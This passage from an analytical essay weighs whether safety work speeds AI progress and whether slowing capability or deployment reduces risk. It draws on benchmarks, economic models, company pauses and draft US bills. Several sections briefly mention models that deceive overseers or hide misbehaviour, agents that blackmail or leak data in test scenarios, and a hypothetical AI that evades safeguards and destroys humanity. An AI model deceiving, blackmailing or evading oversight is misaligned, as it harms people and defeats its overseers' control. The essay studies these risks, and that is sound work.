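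The same formula suggests a good reply to the objection. Raising r from 0.32 to 0.8 would cut the last figure from 64% to 25% without requiring a more capable model. Software companies can install updates automatically, and small firms can move to hosted services whose providers make the repairs. Murphy and Stone accept that large companies' security spending protects some of their customers in this way, though many of those customers also run their own software.

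Timing and access can also favour defenders, even though both sides need the same skill. A software company can search its code for flaws before attackers see the product, and differential access gives defenders the stronger model first.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

Training on human preferences is the usual example of safety research that helped to sell AI. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI worked on the method from 2017, partly as a first step in alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. An assistant that follows instructions is easier to control and to sell. Sterri and Skjelbred say in *Automation and Its Discontents* that preference training and other alignment techniques were arguably crucial to making AI reliably useful, and therefore to its commercial success.

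It is hard to say how much this research sped up the arrival of chatbots. ChatGPT also had a chat window that anyone could use and a better underlying model than the original GPT-3. Training on well-written example conversations might have produced a similar product. Since the method is useful, some company would probably have developed it before long. In that case, safety researchers made chatbots arrive somewhat sooner, and in return got a method that later safety work could build on.

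Measurement is also a problem, because a company can present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They combined the results of a dozen capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

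| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

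Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability, so companies could raise them just by training a larger model. More capable models scored as less safe on the tests of sycophancy and knowledge of weapons.

These results show that making a model more capable raises many so-called safety scores. They don't show that making a model safer raises its capability, so they don't justify the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that safety research and capability research are the same thing. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves, which assumes that the two kinds of research can be at least partly separated.

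The models in that study are now old, and later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' work and decides which are unsafe. Accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but for accuracy on the safe records alone the correlation was only 0.16. So the same test can seem to measure capability or something else, depending on how researchers score it.

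A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. In another test, AgentHarm, the safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, got the highest score.

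Some evidence suggests that safety doesn't simply follow from capability. In the same study, models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that agents' capability and safety have improved only partly in step. It adds that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from larger scale alone.

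Even a safeguard that adds no capability could strengthen the data loop if it lets a company release a model more widely. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds, and the company responds by doubling its number of users. If attempts at misuse also double, the number that succeed stays the same, before counting the effect of the extra usage data. With the invented figures used earlier for misuse, doubling the data raises an attacker's chance of success by about 15%, so the safeguard would have to cut that chance by about 57% to keep successful misuse from rising. If the company would have expanded anyway, the safeguard is a benefit.

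### Safety measures that postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, make a more radical argument. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would get higher before falling and hurt herself more, and an onlooker who knew this should refuse to give her any. The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI, using four assumptions:

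- AI will at some point cause a disaster, such as one that kills 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when this first happens, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first happens.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers find this conclusion highly implausible and present it as a puzzle about which assumption to give up.

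A simple model shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose AI advances through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the same chance of failure, p, at each level, and that a failure at level n does n units of harm. If progress never stops, the average harm from the first failure is 1/p. Cutting p from 20% to 10% then raises it from 5 units to 10, just as the argument predicts. If progress stops after N levels, the expected harm from the first failure is

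[1 − (1 − p)^N × (1 + N × p)] / p.

With ten levels, this comes to 3.4 units when p is 20% and 3.0 when p is 10%, so the safety measure helps. With 13 or more levels, the measure makes the first failure worse.

Failure is also not certain if safety improves quickly enough. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every level, the chance of ever having a failure is about 19%, however far AI progresses. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, and each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety is usually ahead, it may sometimes fall behind, and the later that happens, the more powerful AI will be.

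Another reply is that the first failure matters less than the total harm. In the ten-level example, if every failure counts, halving the risk cuts the expected harm from 11 units to 5.5. The philosophers describe a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They accept that saving the village is right if the later attacks will happen regardless. The choice is harder if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

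The argument therefore depends on small disasters preventing larger ones. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) give an example in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI research, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development in time. They add that this doesn't mean people should let any particular accident happen, since it would cause harm and might do little to bring about a ban.

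Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to accept a greater risk of serious accidents to win support for a ban that may never come or may not be necessary. Accidents are also unreliable as warnings. Companies can describe a small one as a fault they have since fixed, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous system might give no warning at all. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents. They want people to be ready to use any accident that does occur to bring about effective policy.

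Test results and forecasts can prompt some of the restraint that, according to the argument, would follow accidents. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of what the model might be able to do, and Anthropic paused general releases so that its safeguards could catch up. These are decisions by single companies, far short of a worldwide ban.

Readers who discussed the paper online raised two further objections. One was that it overlooks pausing development, a safety measure that keeps AI from becoming more powerful. The other was that developers are rushing ahead even though they know of no promising way to align very advanced AI. If they would build the next system with or without better safeguards, the safeguards don't lead to more powerful AI.

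The argument is also weak against many of the measures that differential technological development recommends. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to ordinary measures that limit damage, such as antiviral drugs, unless those measures encourage faster work on powerful AI, which a stockpile of masks is unlikely to do. The worry applies more to safeguards built into the models, because companies use them to justify releasing stronger models.

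### Remedies that depend on the hazard

Some safety work requires the same technology that creates the risk. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests are AI models, trained on examples that other models wrote. Researchers also can't study how a model deceives its overseers until a model can do so. Slowing AI down could therefore slow the work that makes it safer and leave the exposure window no shorter.

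Whether delaying a model also holds back safety work depends on which model that work needs. If last year's model is good enough to build a filter for this year's, delaying this year's model gives the people building the filter more time. If defenders need the newest model, as they may for finding software flaws, delaying only its public release still lets them work with it first.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

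Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in an attempt to separate a dangerous skill from the model's other abilities. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but the previous model had scored 33%.

The drop of 9.5 percentage points doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The difference could matter more in a long attack. If an attack had five steps, each as hard as a typical task in the test and independent of the others, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61% to 35%. For the previous model, the chance would be 0.4%.

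The comparison with the previous model is less encouraging, because the score still rose by 48 points. It would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Most of the new hacking skill probably came from the model's general improvement at programming and at long tasks, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

The removal doesn't seem to have reduced the model's general ability much, since it was still the best open-weight model a month after its weights came out. This is evidence that the lost skill can be partly separated from general ability. To measure how fully, Moonshot would need to publish ordinary coding scores for versions with and without the material. Some of the lost skill would also have been useful to defenders, who look for the same flaws.

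Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so attackers with enough skill and computing power could train it on the missing material. But for an open-weight model, removing the material still has an advantage over refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of just getting it to stop refusing.

### Whether AI speeds up safety research

AI is already speeding up capability research, at least at Anthropic. If it speeds up safety research as much, faster progress need not leave safety further behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. Researchers can test whether a program works, but a model that seems honest may only have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

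The best evidence that AI can help comes from Anthropic, where AI agents worked as alignment researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) report that the agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified these failures and could measure them, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked. The same methods also may not work as well on the most capable models.

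AI does much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, which had better general abilities but scored near chance or below it.

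This could hold back safety research as a whole, because work that AI can't speed up soon takes most of the time. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / (s / k + 1 − s)

times as fast. Suppose AI does some tasks ten times as fast, and that these make up 90% of capability research but only half of safety research. Capability research then becomes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times. These shares are invented, and capability researchers also need good judgement about what to try. Their advantage is that they can often test a doubtful idea and see whether the score goes up.

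Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI raises productivity as much in safety teams as in others. They suggest that companies test AI on both kinds of research and survey their staff. Trials comparing people working with and without AI would take much more effort, but would not rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. If safety research gains less, a company could move people and computing power to it. In the invented example, the safety team would need nearly three times as many people to keep up, even if each new person added as much as the last.

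## Whether slowing capability or deployment would reduce the risk

Few people object to building defences faster, but holding back models is more controversial. Economists disagree about whether society would learn what it needs to know by waiting.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and that some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster.

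Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it has a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, the chance that it is coming has fallen to about 8%. It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows.

In a simplified form of the model, a sector should switch when

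N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technology. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, where μ is the chance that one is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and the two g's are the technologies' growth rates.

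Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Suppose the new technology is 50% better, the old one has stopped improving, μ is 20%, λ is 10% a year, η is 50% and ρ is 5% a year. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, a sector should switch if D is below 1.6. If it improves by 4%, the limit falls to 1.2. This is because the possible damage grows faster and more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a year's delay gives up about 1% of that value instead of 3%. For a while, the new technology's growing advantage over the old one can outweigh these effects, but eventually faster improvement always means less adoption.

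This argument supports slower deployment but has little bearing on slowing capability. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology improves at the same rate regardless of how many people use it, so their model has no feedback from usage data to capability. If usage data mattered a great deal, waiting would mean losing more progress, but it would also limit the damage a later disaster could do.

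They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. For example, AI-generated disinformation could harm democracy while making money for social media platforms. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, they suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 was a crude version of this idea.

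Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes society learns differently and gets a very different result. His model has two periods, and society notices a harm only by using the technology. If a share x of possible users adopt it in the first period, the chance of noticing a real harm is x. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The technology is harmful with probability μ, and society gives the second period a weight of v.

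If people can stop using the technology once they discover the harm, full adoption is worthwhile when

μ ≤ (1 + v) × b / (d + v × b).

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and v = 0.9, the limit is 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but what it learns about whether to continue is worth more than that loss.

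If adoption can't be reversed and the payoffs stay the same, nobody should adopt the technology at a 30% chance of harm. At a 20% chance, it is best for about 69% of possible users to start, compared with everyone if adoption can be reversed.

Whether to wait or to use the technology now therefore depends on whether use reveals the harm and whether people can then undo it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, argues, however, that misinformation, disruption to education and effects on jobs are hard to assess outside the real world. OpenAI's experience supports Gans on this point, since the company discovered important problems with GPT-3 and GPT-4o only after releasing them.

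A company can change a hosted model within days, so many mistakes are reversible, but nobody can recall published weights. Society also might not have the evidence that it should stop until an engineered pandemic has already begun. Delay is therefore easiest to justify for dangerous biological capabilities and for publishing the weights of strong models. For most everyday uses of a hosted chatbot, Gans has the better argument.

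*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than releasing everything at once. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that when regulators don't know how learning will work, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation gives the best worst-case result. For AI, the limit could be a maximum number of users during a trial.

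### Time spent in danger

Halting technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that faster progress can reduce the total chance of catastrophe because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. If X is the sum of the yearly risks, the chance of survival is e^−X. At a risk of 1% a year, society has a 61% chance of surviving a stage that lasts 50 years and a 78% chance if it lasts 25.

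As growth makes people richer, extra consumption also matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible government gives up more consumption to reduce risk. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, in what Aschenbrenner and Trammell call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth makes the fall come sooner. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

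This result can fail if developing technology is itself dangerous. A reader in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* uses Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, some of them deadly. Drawing faster brings a deadly ball sooner but doesn't change the chance of eventually drawing one. Faster development increases the overall risk if the danger it creates rises more than proportionally with its pace, as a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026) explains.

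A simple example shows what is at stake. Let g be the speed of progress compared with today's, s the yearly risk from existing technology, and c the yearly risk from developing new technology at today's speed. If the development risk rises with the square of the speed, the total risk over a fixed amount of progress is proportional to

s / g + c × g,

which is lowest when g = √(s / c). If existing technology is four times as dangerous as development, the best speed is twice today's. If development is four times as dangerous, the best speed is half of today's. Stopping for good is never best as long as s is above zero.

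Nobody knows these values for AI, but speed probably matters, because exposure lasts longer when new dangers arrive faster than defenders can deal with them.

Another condition is that safety spending keeps up. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that bad enough policy can reverse their result. If AI advances in months while governments take years to change their budgets, growth may speed up the danger more than the response. In his 2020 version of the argument, Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research quickly becomes less productive.

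According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of risk, when technology is the more plausible source. The 2024 version makes risk depend on the level of technology, which answers part of this objection.

The growth argument is strongest against slowing all technology. Differential technological development would slow a few dangerous capabilities while medicine, clean energy and protective work continued, so society could still get richer and spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses related growth models to argue that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, because societies tend to prioritize safety more as they get richer.

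### When one company holds back

Anthropic slowed both training and deployment in November 2026. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The pause on general releases was a separate decision, made after Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

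Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This is the only one of the three measures aimed directly at the research loop.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time such measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds an estimate for a stricter measure, a limit on the share of computing power that companies can use for capabilities research.

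| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
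| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | About a year |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve existing models while they wait. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and says the estimates for the 60–90-day wait are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. But they use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

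The estimate also measures the delay in capabilities, which wasn't Anthropic's main aim. If Anthropic's security staff use the six weeks well, they could complete six weeks' work on protecting the weights while dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later, which could shorten the exposure window by much more than two or three days. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this is happening. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

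A company that stops alone can't delay the frontier by more than its lead over the next developer. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. Its rivals might slow down a little if they had been distilling its models, but they could continue their own research.

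Another reader, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose its managers think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they lead and 60% if another company does. If stopping would only hand over the lead, they should continue. The answer changes if stopping might persuade everyone to slow down. If a joint slowdown had a 95% chance of going well, stopping would be better as long as the chance of persuading the others was above

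(80 − 60) / (95 − 60) ≈ 57%.

These percentages are guesses, and managers have a financial interest in believing that their own company is the safest.

Amodei hopes to influence rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that companies nearly always become more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. He accepts that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that a company can set an example from second place.

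Delaying a release may cost a company less than people assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose sharply after the news. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of good management or expected it to be short. A longer delay might worry them.

### Rules for every developer

If rivals limit what one company can achieve by slowing down alone, a useful slowdown has to cover all of them. Amodei is open to governments either capping the computing power that companies use for AI research or stopping companies from training and deploying more capable models until their safeguards improve. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for finishing the safeguards. Lifland prefers the cap because an auditor can measure computing power, while he doubts that anyone can yet judge risks well enough to avoid disputes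 over which models to block.

A cap on research computing could also increase deployment. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. That would probably produce more usage data and revenue, but it would weaken the research loop, which seems to be the stronger cause of acceleration. The cap would not stop people from misusing existing models.

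Rules in one country also leave foreign competitors free to continue. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the US to pursue safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

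Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while keeping safe, current AI applications available. This would separate a slowdown in capability from a slowdown in deployment, so the public would keep most of today's benefits. Because the two governments don't trust each other, each would need ways to check that the other was complying.

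Three US proposals to regulate AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and give the regulator the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three proposals and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would help keep dangerous abilities from the public, but a company could still use an unapproved model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that deals directly with the research loop. It would put government evaluators inside companies, have models tested before internal use as well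 as before release, and allow limits on the growth of capabilities.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of tasks that proprietary models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, the rate Mozilla calculated, they will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by the time those measures take effect.

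### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Any delay keeps useful models from people who would benefit. Amodei entered AI because he thought it could speed up the search for treatments, and a safer model released next year cannot help a patient who dies this year. Acemoglu and Lensman find that short delays sacrifice little of a fast-growing technology's total future value, but their calculation discounts the future and adds everyone's gains together, so it does not show who loses from the delay.

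Rules can also discourage work that nobody meant to restrict. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. The effect on AI could be smaller or larger, but this risk is a reason to define the dangerous capabilities narrowly.

Restricting public access to the strongest models also has a political drawback, because the companies that build them can still use them, along with the governments and organisations they approve. A pause on release alone may widen the gap between these insiders and everyone else, since companies can use their unreleased models to build better ones. Slowing capability research avoids this problem, at least among the companies it covers. Anthropic's limits on internal use also reduce it, though Anthropic decides when to lift them.

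In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restriction as a general strategy. They say the knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread and the cost of building them is falling, so governments could keep the models from spreading only through intrusive controls. In their view, those controls would concentrate power and make society depend on a few providers, whose mistakes would then affect everyone.

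They want governments to build resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Much of the defence would be outside the model. A model often can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email service can look for signs of phishing and a bank can stop a suspicious payment. Like software patches, these defences work whichever model the criminal used.

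The best open-weight models follow the frontier so quickly that a restriction that depends on keeping a capability scarce may last only months, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. Toner accepts this in her plan for an adaptation buffer, which would use those months to prepare. All three want many of the same defences, and differ mainly on whether a temporary delay is worth its drawbacks.

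The strongest reply to them starts from their own expectation that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and rearrange their work. Defences depend on the same organisations, many of which install even security updates late. Slow adoption therefore limits some dangers but also slows the growth of resilience.

Resilience is also less reassuring against engineered pandemics, because society can't safely learn from repeated failures. Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement by agreeing, in a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. The evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic makes that exception more important than it seemed in 2025, though it doesn't show that hospitals or banks will change faster.

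### Protective work without a delay

Most of these objections don't apply to a programme to speed up protection. Better systems for detecting harm would help regulators learn from use, as Gans wants, and the growth argument relies on richer societies spending more on safety. A country can improve its outbreak monitoring without giving up the lead in AI or withdrawing a model from public use.

The worry about competition applies only where protective work uses the same people and chips as capability research. A company that moves its best engineers to safety may fall behind, but a government that pays for air filters will not affect competition between AI developers. Concentrated power remains a concern when companies give selected defenders early access to stronger models, though the companies can reduce it by sharing the results widely.

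However, faster protective work can't always replace a delay. More money can pay for several vaccine trials at once, but researchers must still wait a year to learn whether protection lasts that long. If a dangerous biological capability is months away and the defence needs years, society also has to slow the capability or keep it from people who would misuse it.
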